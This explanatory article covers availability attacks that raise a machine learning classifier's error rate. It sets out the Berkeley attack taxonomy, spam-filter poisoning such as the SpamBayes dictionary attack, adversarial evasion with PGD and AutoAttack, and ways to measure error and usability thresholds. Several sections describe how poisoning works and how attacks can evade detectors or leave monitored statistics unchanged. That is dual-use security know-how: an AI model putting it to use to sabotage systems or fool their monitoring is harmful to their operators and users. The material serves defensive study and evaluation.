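# Attacks that make a machine learning system unusable by raising its error rate

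## How does making a classifier unusable differ from fooling it once?

An availability attack aims to make a machine learning system unusable. An attacker can do this by ordinary means, such as flooding the server the system runs on, or by making the learned part of the system give so many wrong answers that the people who rely on the system are better off without it. In the better-known kind of attack, which security researchers call an integrity attack, the attacker alters one input, such as an email or a photograph, so that the system gets that input wrong but otherwise goes on working.

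The spam filter is the standard example of both kinds of attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work in the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes of wording could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping it readable. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. During training, a learning algorithm takes correctly labeled messages and picks a rule that reproduces their labels well. During deployment, the filter applies that rule to new mail.

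Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual training procedure as

f* = argmin Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where f ranges over the candidate rules, x is a training message and y its true label. The term ℓ is a penalty for each wrong answer. The term ρ is a further penalty on complicated rules, with weight λ, and it discourages the algorithm from memorising accidents of the training set. The procedure rests on an assumption: that tomorrow's mail will come from the same distribution as the mail in the training set. Anyone who can send email can break that assumption, either by changing what the filter learns from or by changing what it meets afterwards.

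A spam filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it marks as spam, and its false negative rate is the share of spam that it lets into the inbox. Its clean error is its error rate when nobody is attacking. Suppose that a filter handles 1,000 messages a week, half of them spam, and misclassifies ten, for a clean error of 1%. A spammer who gets one more message through has fooled the filter, but one extra error gives the owner little reason to stop using it. If an attack instead makes the filter mark 200 of the 500 legitimate messages as spam, the false positive rate is 40%, and the owner has to go through the spam folder by hand, which is the work the filter was meant to save.

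An attacker typically fools a finished classifier with an adversarial perturbation, a change to data, often small, chosen to make a model err. Spammers made such changes before the term existed. They misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images, and when filters began to extract that text with character recognition, they added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker who wants to succeed will make the change as large as the situation allows, contrary to the common belief that a perturbation should be as small as possible. For spam, the limit is partly commercial, because a badly garbled advertisement sells less.

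### Influence, violation and specificity

Researchers usually sort these attacks along three axes, using a scheme from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the scheme, and Barreno and colleagues applied it in detail to spam filters in 2010.

*Influence* describes what the attacker can affect. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data and so helps to shape the classifier's rule. In an exploratory attack, the attacker cannot change the rule and can only send inputs to the finished classifier and perhaps observe how it classifies them. Later writers mostly call these attacks poisoning and evasion.

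*Violation* concerns the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the classifier as false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually by way of false positives. (Huang, Joseph and colleagues later added a third violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from a model; such attacks do not aim at errors.)

*Specificity* concerns how many inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted attack aims at one input or a small set, and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class. Barreno and colleagues treat all three axes as matters of degree, especially specificity.

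They also describe the contest as a game, which helps show why the axes are separate. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses how to generate the deployment inputs and, in a causative attack, part of the training data. Training produces a rule f, which labels the deployment data, and the defender's total loss is Σ C(x, f(x), y), where C assigns a loss to each combination of input, given label and true label. Influence determines which moves are available to the attacker. Violation determines which kind of error gives the defender a high loss, and specificity determines whether that loss is concentrated on a few inputs or spread over many. The kind of error and the number of inputs affected can therefore vary independently.

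Suppose an attacker wants a business to miss one email, an order from a customer. The attacker guesses some of the words in the order and sends the business spam that contains them. When the filter next trains on its accumulated mail, it learns to associate those words with spam, and it discards the order when it arrives. This is a targeted availability attack, because the harm is a false positive and only one message matters. A spammer with several campaigns might instead alter each one in various ways and keep whichever version gets through. This is an indiscriminate integrity attack, because the harm consists of false negatives and the spammer does not care which messages get through.

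Barreno and colleagues give a spam example for all eight combinations.

| What the attacker controls, and how specific the aim is | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Training data; targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Training data; indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several spams | Train the filter to block legitimate mail broadly |
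| Deployment inputs only; targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
| Deployment inputs only; indiscriminate | Disguise any spam | Flood any of several inboxes |

The causative availability attacks, which the group carried out against a real filter called SpamBayes, fit the scheme well, but the exploratory ones fit less well. In the example behind the last two entries of the right-hand column, the attacker sends out spam with the victim's address in the "From" line. The victim's inbox then fills with so many bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints that the real mail is too hard to find. This denies service without a single classification error, because the replies are not spam and the filter is right to let them through. In 2010, when they were concerned with classifiers that sorted mail and network traffic, Barreno and colleagues had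 the impression that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon. They suspected that this was because an attacker who cannot touch the training data has better ways to deny service.

In this scheme, a "targeted" attack is one meant to get a particular input misread. In work on image classifiers, which choose among many classes, the word often means instead that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for this second meaning. An attack is error-specific if it aims at one chosen wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli adopt the term and warn about the conflicting uses of "targeted". An attacker who only wants to make a classifier useless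 usually has no reason to care which wrong class it outputs.

### What counts as unavailable

The researchers who proposed the violation axis defined availability one way in 2006 and another in 2010, and a later standard defines it a third way. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes "effectively unusable". They called it a broader class of attack than integrity. By 2010, the emphasis had moved to denial of service through false positives. This narrower definition is based on the purpose of a security classifier, which is to keep attackers away from what it protects without disrupting normal business. A false negative fails to keep an attacker out, while a false positive makes the learner itself turn away a legitimate input.

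*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) then returned to the 2006 wording. Three of the 2010 paper's four authors also worked on it. Its list of definitions includes errors of both kinds and an unusable system, but the explanation a few lines later still describes an availability violation as harmless inputs filtered out by mistake. The two definitions conflict in cases that matter.

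The attack that loses a single order is an availability attack under the false-positive definition, but hardly under the unusable-system definition, since one error in a thousand messages leaves the filter as useful as before. The 2006 paper partly resolves this by defining a targeted availability attack as one that makes the system unusable for one person or service. Huang and colleagues nevertheless list their own attack on a single chosen email among the availability attacks, which suggests that in practice they were using the false-positive definition.

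An attacker might also make a spam filter pass all spam while never blocking a legitimate message. Under the 2010 scheme, this is an integrity violation, however complete the failure. But the owner effectively no longer has a filter. If unusability is the criterion, this attack clearly qualifies, even though every error is a false negative and the definition, read literally, requires both false negatives and false positives.

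The false-positive definition also does not cover some errors when there are more than two classes. A classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat has produced neither a false positive nor a false negative in the security sense. The original analysis covered only two classes and left the rest to future work, which partly acknowledged this limit. Later definitions therefore refer to normal operation. Biggio and Roli call an attack that causes misclassifications an availability attack if it compromises the system's normal operation and an integrity attack if it does not. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of training-data attacks, draws much the same distinction and treats an availability violation as a denial of service for legitimate users. These definitions work for any number of classes, but they leave open where normal operation ends, which depends on how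 many errors a user can tolerate.

The third definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose terminology other authors have begun to adopt. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that keeps other users or processes from "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. The definition does not mention errors at all. Still, the attacks on predictive models that they list under availability include three that work mainly through errors:

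- data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples;
- clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples but has no say over their labels;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the parameters of the model directly.

They describe availability poisoning as degrading the whole model "to effectively prevent its use", which is close to the 2006 wording. They index evasion, which means perturbing inputs at deployment, only under integrity.

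Definitions differ on how to classify an attack in which someone sits between the mail server and the filter and alters every message, so that the filter is wrong about nearly all of them. Under the 2010 definition, the attack violates availability if legitimate mail now looks like spam, integrity if spam now looks legitimate, and both if both happen. Under the definition of 2006 and 2011, an attack that causes enough errors is an availability attack, whatever the direction of the errors and whether they begin in the training data or in the inputs. The NIST taxonomy classifies the same attack as evasion, and therefore as a violation of integrity, but would classify it as an availability attack if the attacker had caused the same error rate by corrupting the training set. Vassilev and colleagues also treat universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that cause errors when added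 to most inputs, as a form of evasion.

Other sources are as unclear as NIST on this point. Biggio and Roli define an availability attack by its effect on normal operation, which should cover an attacker who perturbs every input, but their table of attackers' goals and capabilities has an empty cell for availability attacks through test data. The table of impacts in *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks of this kind, lists "Incorrect Outputs for All Inputs" as an availability attack but gives it a code ending in I, the letter that marks integrity attacks in the same table.

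Whether evasion is better classed as an attack on integrity or on availability seems to depend on the attacked share, the fraction of a system's inputs that the attacker can alter. An attacker normally alters only his own inputs, and when the share is small the system still works. A spammer who rewrites his own spam, for example, does not stop anyone else's mail from arriving. The NIST definition explicitly concerns access by *other* users and processes, so it is reasonable to treat him as an integrity attacker. An attacker in the middle, however, can spoil the results of people who have only used the service. When the attacked share approaches one, the service may reply promptly, but its answers are wrong, so nobody has reliable access and availability has broken down on the natural reading of NIST's words. The effect on the user therefore seems a better criterion than the route of the attack.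 Filing by route looks more like a record of which attacks researchers had mostly studied than a consequence of the definition.

The Berkeley scheme keeps violation and specificity apart, but later work on poisoning tends to merge them. Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into indiscriminate ones, which maximise the error on ordinary test inputs; targeted ones, which cause errors on a chosen set of inputs; and backdoor attacks, which cause errors only on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. They still treat violation as a separate property. Vassilev and colleagues instead define availability poisoning as degrading the model on all inputs, and class targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations. The poisoning attack that loses a single customer's order is therefore a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme but an integrity attack in theirs. Anyone comparing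 results across this literature has to check how each experiment changed the error rate, because the label may not make this clear.

An attack can also make a system less available without causing errors. NIST's list of availability attacks includes energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends a model inputs that make it use far more time or electricity than usual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, explains that a single harmless-looking input of ordinary size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation, and that the prediction may well stay the same, often by design. An operator who watches only the model's accuracy may then see nothing wrong. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could delay mail by sending many emails with pictures, because filters that analyse images take much longer than filters that read text. Attacks that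 only slow a model down call for other measurements, such as response time and energy use, and fall outside the subject of raising a system's error rate.

### What the attacker gains

The motive for getting one spam message past a filter is obvious, but making the filter fail across the board earns an attacker no money by itself. Barreno and colleagues suggest two reasons to do it. A spammer may want the filter to discard so many legitimate messages that the user switches it off and then sees the spammer's advertisements. Or an unscrupulous business owner may want to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. In their network security example, a merchant causes an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in, to mistake a rival shop's customers for intruders and block them. The 2006 paper had already asked whether an attacker could degrade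 such a system until its administrators had to disable it.

Researchers constructed these scenarios and do not present them as cases they had observed. In the actual attacks they describe on deployed filters, spammers disguised their spam, which is an evasion attack on the filter's integrity.

The two motives differ in whether the attacker wants the victim to notice the errors. The spammer attacks availability as a means to an integrity violation, since once the filter is off, all the spam gets through and the spammer no longer has to disguise it. This works only if the error rate is high enough that the user notices and gives up on the filter. The competitor needs the victim to keep trusting the filter, because a business that notices its missing orders will look in the spam folder or turn off the filter and recover them. The competitor's attack therefore has to cause errors on the right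 messages while keeping the overall error rate low enough that nobody thinks to check. Barreno and colleagues make a related observation about failures in general, that users who detect one may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, but the risks can be even greater when they don't detect it.

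## How is a classifier's error rate under attack measured?

The error rate of a deployed classifier under attack depends on how often it gets altered inputs wrong and on how many of its inputs the attacker can alter. Let q be the attacked share, e0 the clean error and ea the error rate on attacked inputs. Out of N inputs, the attacker alters qN, and the classifier gets ea·qN of those wrong. It also gets e0·(1 − q)N of the untouched inputs wrong. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives the operational error rate, the share of all inputs that the system gets wrong in use:

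E = (1 − q)·e0 + q·ea

Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 2% and an attack makes it wrong on 90% of the inputs the attacker alters. If the attacker can alter 1% of the inputs, E is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90%, or 2.9%, and most users would not notice the difference. If the attacker can alter half of them, E is 46%. The attack's success rate is 90% in both cases, so it is hard to judge availability from the success rate without also knowing q. Rearranging the formula gives E − e0 = q·(ea − e0), so even an attack that never fails cannot add more than q to the error rate. To raise this classifier's error to 10%, the attacker must alter about 9% of its inputs.

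The formula assumes the classifier still errs at the rate e0 on the inputs the attacker leaves alone. This assumption fails if the attacker alters the easy inputs, because the rest are harder than average. It also fails if the system retrains on live data, because the altered inputs can change how the classifier treats unaltered inputs too.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (*A Few Large Shifts*, 2025) use the same formula, written for accuracy instead of error. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labeled 92.49% of the unaltered photographs correctly and none of those altered by either of two strong attacks. By the formula, an attacker who altered 1% of its inputs would raise its error only from 7.5% to 8.4%.

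Whether a defense is worth having also depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. Yun and colleagues added a detector that refuses inputs it judges to be altered. When they set it to refuse 5% of harmless inputs by mistake, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 88.70%. Under AutoAttack, the stronger standard test, the system handled 88.86% of attacked photographs as intended. At these rates, the detector lowers total error only if the attacker alters more than about 4% of the inputs, because below that its false alarms add more errors than it prevents. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to such tests, likewise warns that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

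Yun and colleagues count a refused attack as a success for the defense, which makes sense if the attacker submitted his own input and wanted it to get through. It makes less sense if he altered someone else's input, because that person gets no answer. In the AutoAttack test, the classifier alone misclassified every attacked photograph, so ea for a legitimate user whose input was altered is 100% with or without the detector. A measure of availability therefore has to count refusals of legitimate users' inputs as failures.

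Laboratory studies usually choose q, the share of hostile queries, for convenience. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) sets it to one half in its main evaluations and acknowledges that the real share depends on the environment. The choice can affect even the clean error of a defense that adapts to attacks. When the experimenters reran their defenses without attacks or retraining, the clean accuracy of one fell from 91.55% to 90.91%.

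### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker alters every input in the worst way the test allows. It corresponds to q = 1, where E = ea and robust accuracy is 1 − ea. For images, the test usually limits the attacker to changes no larger than a fixed size ε. A common limit is 8/255, which means no color value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

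According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues popularized the term for accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD begins at a random point close to the original image x and repeats the step

x′ ← P(x′ + α·sign(∇L(f(x′), y)))

Here L is the penalty for a wrong answer, y is the true label, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each color value to increase the penalty. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and P then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit.

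A robust accuracy can be interpreted only alongside its ε, the limit on how much the attack may change the input. Yun and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit on the overall size of the change instead of on each value. The undefended classifier's robust accuracy was 39.97% at a limit of 0.1, 6.21% at 0.2 and zero at 0.6. Researchers can also fix the attack's success rate and measure the size of the change it needs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, recorded the smallest distortion that let PGD succeed on 90% of images. For one undefended classifier of vegetable seeds, this distortion shrank about tenfold as the images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Robust accuracy on the small images used in most benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to the robustness of a system that takes larger ones.

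Robust accuracy is an incomplete forecast of what users will experience because it does not account for the share of inputs that are attacked. It also assumes that the attacker can tailor a change to each input, often with full knowledge of the model, which is hard to do when the inputs come from other people. The test is too easy in another respect, because a real attacker has no reason to keep changes within the size limit ε.

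An attack can miss a damaging change that exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Some defenses score well because they hide the gradient that PGD follows, a failure called gradient masking, but a better attack can still find the damaging changes.

Researchers now usually follow the 2019 guide's checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes: adapt the attack to the defense, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to stop improving. AutoAttack covers the last two items automatically. It combines four attacks that the tester does not have to tune: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, one attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and one that needs no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026)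 calls AutoAttack the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's inventors reran the tests on more than 50 defended models, they got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defense that its designers had not seen, so it can underestimate the error rate. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defense that gives each real class a "dummy" partner. Training steers attacked images toward the partner of their true class, and in use the system translates the partner back into the true class. AutoAttack works by pushing the true class's score below that of another class. The easiest other class to promote is the dummy partner, so the attack reaches its goal while the system still gives the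 right answer. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together. On CIFAR-10, with the same ε of 8/255, the measured robust accuracy of a leading defense of this kind fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under the new attack. This raised the value of ea to put into the formula from 41% to 70% for the same model.

The detector of Yun and colleagues did even worse once the attack took it into account. At the same 5% false alarm setting, robust accuracy was 88.86% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and between 20.72% and 23.39% under an attack that tries to fool the detector and the classifier at once. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that the first figure is unsafe to rely on. Combining the detector with a classifier already trained on attacked images raised robust accuracy under the second attack to above 93%. Vassilev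 and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defense to try to break it, and to report accuracy and robustness together. They add that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because the papers make different assumptions.

### Fooling rate

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), the original paper on the subject, reports its results this way, and most later work on universal perturbations does the same. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) gives the formula as the number of test images x with C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), divided by the number of test images, where C is the classifier and δ the perturbation. Because the formula doesn't use the true labels, the fooling rate is not an error rate, and a tester can compute it without knowing the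 right answers.

Suppose that a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and that a perturbation changes its answer on 60 of the 100, a fooling rate of 60%. If all 60 were images it had labeled correctly, accuracy falls to 20%. But the perturbation may also turn wrong answers into right ones. If it corrects all 20 wrong answers and changes only 40 right ones, accuracy is 60%. The same fooling rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 20% to 60%.

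Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on clean inputs, and a perturbation changes 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With many classes, a wrong answer that changes usually becomes a different wrong answer. If none become right, accuracy under attack is 80% × 40%, or 32%. With only two classes, every wrong answer that changes becomes right, which adds 20% × 60%, or 12 percentage points, and brings accuracy to 44%.

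Some papers use the same term for something else. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, computes its fooling rate only on images that the classifier got right to begin with, and counts how many of these it then gets wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this the attack success rate. It does determine accuracy, as long as the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong:

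accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Substituting this into the operational error formula gives E = e0 + q·(1 − e0)·s, where s is the attack success rate. If a paper reports that an attack "fools" a model 60% of the time, a reader needs to check how the paper defines that rate before using this formula.

Neither quantity measures how bad the new answer is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) gives the example of a mixing bowl that different attacks cause a classifier to label as various other objects. Some of these objects look much like a mixing bowl, but "wool" and "viaduct" do not. The fooling rate counts all of these errors equally, though a photo search user might tolerate the first kind and abandon the service over the second.

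### Accuracy lost to poisoning

Measuring a poisoning attack means comparing two models. The tester trains one on clean data and another, by the same procedure, on data that includes the attacker's examples, and tests both on the same clean data, which neither has seen. The result is a drop in accuracy at a stated poisoning budget β, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls:

Δ(β) = accuracy of the clean model − accuracy of the poisoned model

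Reports have to state how they count β. An attacker who adds 100 examples to 1,000 clean ones controls 100/1,100 of the training set, or about 9%. An attacker who replaces 100 of the 1,000 controls 10% and has also removed some clean data. Training is also partly random, so a small Δ from a single pair of models may come from the random starting point rather than the poison.

The test data are clean because the poisoned model makes its extra errors on ordinary inputs. In the operational formula, poisoning raises e0 even when q is zero. The poisoning budget is therefore not comparable to the attacked share. An attacker who alters 1% of live inputs can add at most one percentage point to the error rate, but one who alters 1% of the training data can add more, because the model applies the rule it learned from that data to every input.

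### Errors by class

A single error rate can hide most of an attack's damage. Barreno and colleagues trained the spam filter SpamBayes on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. It recognized 97% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. When attack messages filled with the words of a spell-checker's dictionary made up 1% of the training messages, the filter recognized only 66% of legitimate mail but 98% of spam. On a test set with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would fall only from 88.5% to 82%, even though the share of legitimate mail that the filter failed to recognize rose from 3% to 34%.

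SpamBayes can label a message "unsure" instead of spam or legitimate, so its error rate depends on what happens to unsure messages. After the attack, the filter marked 12% of legitimate messages as spam and another 23% as unsure. The false positive rate is 12% if the user sees the unsure messages, and about 35% if those messages go to a folder that nobody opens.

Error rates for each class also show whom an attack on the inputs has harmed. In the earlier example, the classifier has a clean error of 2% and the attack succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose half of all mail is spam. If spammers alter all of their own messages and no others, q is 50% and E is 46%, but the false positive rate stays at 2% and legitimate senders get the same service as before. If someone on the network instead alters half of the messages of each kind, E is again 46%, but the false positive rate also rises to 46%. Evaluators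 should therefore apply the formula to each class separately, with one q for harmless inputs and another for harmful ones.

A classifier with many classes needs a separate error rate for each class. "Universal adversarial perturbations" (2016) found that its perturbations mostly pushed images into a few "dominant" labels. Under such an attack, the classifier may still label images from a dominant class correctly while mislabeling almost all images from other classes, and an average error rate would hide this difference. Whether the system is still worth using then depends on how common each class is and how much harm each kind of error does.

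### Measuring a system in use

Test sets come with the right answers, but live inputs do not. The most direct remedy is an audit: the operator draws a random sample of recent inputs, has people label them, and compares their labels with the classifier's. If the true error rate is p and the sample has n inputs, about 95% of such audits will give an estimate within

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a classifier's true error rate is 5%, an audit of 200 inputs will usually measure it as between roughly 2% and 8%, and an audit of 1,000 as between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many labels. The same arithmetic applies to laboratory results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

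Small attacks therefore take more labels to detect than large ones. In the first example, an attacker with 1% of the inputs raised the error from 2% to 2.9%. The operator would need about 1,400 labels to get a margin of error as small as that difference. When the attacker had half of the inputs and the error was 46%, an audit of just 20 labels would typically give an estimate between 24% and 68%, well above 2%.

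These intervals assume that the sampled inputs are independent. Attacks often come in campaigns, and if 50 of the 200 sampled messages are copies of one template, the filter will probably get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The intervals also assume a random sample. User complaints are not a random sample, because users complain about spam in the inbox but may never learn of an order that the filter threw away.

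To measure false positives, the operator needs enough legitimate inputs in the sample. If only one input in ten is legitimate, an audit of 200 contains about 20 of them. The operator can often get a better estimate by sampling blocked and delivered messages separately and weighting the results by the size of each group. For example, if a filter blocks 600 messages a week and delivers 400, and the operator estimates from the samples that one in six of the blocked messages and 95% of the delivered ones are legitimate, then about 100 legitimate messages were blocked and 380 delivered. The false positive rate is 100/480, or 21%. An operator who audited only the blocked messages would find that 17% of them were legitimate, but couldn't calculate the false positive rate from that without also auditing the delivered messages.

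Labels also arrive late. A bank may learn only after weeks that a payment was fraudulent, and until then its error estimate describes the system as it was before. Averaging makes the delay worse. If the error jumps from 2% to 46% and the operator watches a 30-day average, three days of fully labeled attack traffic raise the average to only 6.4%. Some labels never arrive, because blocking a payment prevents the bank from seeing whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent. The labels that arrive therefore describe mainly the inputs that the classifier let through, while an availability attack does its damage among those it blocked.

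An operator can avoid the delay by testing the live system on inputs whose answers are known. This will quickly reveal a poisoned or damaged model, because such a model gets ordinary inputs wrong. It will not reveal an attacker who alters other people's inputs before they reach the system, unless the test inputs travel by the same path.

### Estimates without labels

Because labels are slow and expensive to collect, operators may try to infer the error rate from the classifier's behavior alone. Each method depends on a relationship between behavior and error rate that held on clean data, and an attacker can try to break that relationship.

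The simplest method uses the classifier's confidence. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and if these probabilities are well calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The average confidence over a day's inputs then estimates that day's accuracy. But probabilities that are well calibrated on clean data may not be on attacked data. PGD can keep raising the penalty after the label has changed, which may leave the classifier confident in its wrong answer. If the classifier were wrong on every input with 99% confidence, the estimated error rate would be 1%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped as soon as the label changed, to find the smallest distortion. An attack that does this leaves inputs near the boundary between classes, where confidence tends to be lower, so this method is more likely to detect it.

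Treating disagreement between two separately trained models as a sign of error has a similar weakness. A perturbation made for one model often works on another, and both may then give the same wrong answer.

Another method watches how often the classifier gives each answer. Let π be the true share of spam, t the share of spam that the filter catches and r its false positive rate. The share of mail that it marks as spam is then

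m = π·t + (1 − π)·r

An operator who knows t and r from earlier tests can observe m and solve for π to update the error estimate as the mix of mail changes. This works only while t and r stay the same. Suppose a filter catches 99% of spam with a false positive rate of 1%, and half of all mail is spam. The filter marks 50% of messages as spam. If an attack raises the false positive rate to 40%, the filter marks 69.5%. An operator who still uses the old t and r would conclude that spam had risen to 70% of all mail and that the error rate was still 1%, when it is actually 20.5%. An attacker who can cause errors in both directions can leave m unchanged. If the filter misclassifies 40% of the spam and 40% of the legitimate mail, it marks half of all messages as spam, as it did before the attack.

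A detector of altered inputs can provide an estimate of q, the share of inputs that are attacked, and the operator can then work out E if ea is known. In the AutoAttack test by Yun and colleagues, the detector flagged 5% of harmless inputs and 88.86% of attacked ones. At those rates, if the attacker alters 10% of inputs, the detector flags 13.4% of all inputs, and the operator can correctly calculate that q is 10%. If an attack designed to evade the detector lowers the 88.86% rate to 20%, the detector flags only 6.5% of all inputs, and the same calculation puts q at 1.8% when it is still 10%.

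Better detectors will help, but they have limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is a hard problem. They also cite an impossibility result for detecting unusual inputs that overlap with normal ones. An alarm from any of these methods is a good reason to start labeling, but a normal reading is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if the attacker knows what the operator is watching. A random audit is harder to evade because the attacker doesn't know which inputs people will check, and changing the classifier's answer doesn't change the labels people assign.

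## How many errors make a classifier unusable?

A classifier is unusable once its owner would do better with an alternative, and some alternatives need no learning. The owner of a spam filter could instead deliver every message or block every message. With many classes, the owner could give every input the label of the most common class. If ten classes are equally common, this fixed answer is wrong 90% of the time, but if one class makes up 95% of the inputs, it is wrong only 5% of the time. If all errors are equally harmful, an attack that raises the classifier's error rate above that of the fixed answer makes the classifier unusable.

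Whether a classifier is usable usually depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. If 100 payments in 100,000 are fraudulent, a program that calls every payment legitimate has an error rate of only 0.1%. A detector that catches 99 of the frauds but also flags 1% of the legitimate payments makes 999 false alarms and one miss, for an error rate of 1%. Most banks would still prefer the detector, even though it makes ten times as many errors. A usability threshold therefore has to account for how much harm each kind of error does.

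### The break-even point of a filter

Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful and TPR the true positive rate, the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches. FPR is the false positive rate, cFN is the cost of a miss and cFP is the cost of a false alarm. Without a filter, every harmful input gets through, and the average cost per input is

π·cFN

With the filter, the owner pays for the harmful inputs it misses and the harmless ones it blocks:

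π·(1 − TPR)·cFN + (1 − π)·FPR·cFP

The filter therefore saves π·TPR·cFN and adds (1 − π)·FPR·cFP. It is worse than no filter when the added cost is larger than the saving, which happens when

FPR > π·TPR·cFN / ((1 − π)·cFP)

Take a spam filter that catches 80% of spam, with half of all mail being spam. If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as seeing a spam message, the limit is 0.8/10, or 8%. If it is fifty times as bad, the limit is 1.6%. The limit falls quickly as harmful inputs become rarer, because the filter then has less to catch and more harmless inputs to get wrong. For the same 80% catch rate, the highest tolerable false positive rates are:

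| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Half of inputs harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 8.9% | 0.81% |
| 10 times | 8% | 0.89% | 0.08% |
| 50 times | 1.6% | 0.18% | 0.02% |

An attacker can bring a filter to its limit by raising its false positive rate or by getting more spam through, which lowers the limit. If the filter catches only 40% of spam instead of 80%, the limit drops from 8% to 4%. If it catches none, blocking a single legitimate message makes it worse than no filter.

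The operational error formula also gives the share of legitimate mail that an attacker in the middle would have to alter. Suppose that the filter normally blocks 1% of legitimate messages but blocks 90% of those the attacker alters. If we apply the formula to legitimate mail alone, the attacker reaches the 8% limit by altering about 8% of legitimate messages, and the 1.6% limit by altering only about 0.7%.

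When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the owner should compare the filter with blocking everything. Suppose one in 100 email attachments a company receives contains malware, and a miss does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless attachment. If blocking one harmless attachment counts as one unit of damage, a ban on all attachments does 99 units of damage for every 100 that arrive. A filter that catches 80% of the malware and blocks 1% of the harmless attachments results in about 201 units, twice as much as the ban. At that false positive rate, the filter has to catch slightly more than 90% of the malware to beat the ban. An attacker who disguises enough malware to push the catch rate below 90% makes the filter worse than a ban without causing any false alarms.

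Owners often have a better fallback than either extreme, such as last year's version of the filter or a short list of blocked senders. If the fallback has a true positive rate of TPR₀ and a false positive rate of FPR₀, the limit becomes

FPR₀ + π·(TPR − TPR₀)·cFN / ((1 − π)·cFP)

With a fallback that catches 60% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, the 8% limit in the first example falls to 2.5%. A good fallback reduces the damage an attack must do before the owner should switch, but it also reduces what the owner loses by switching.

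### The 10% judgement

Barreno and colleagues give one of the few explicit thresholds in the security literature, remarking after their dictionary attack on SpamBayes that even a 10% false positive rate "renders a spam filter unusable". They did not measure this threshold. Their experiments counted misclassified messages, and the paper reports no user study or estimate of the harm from a lost message.

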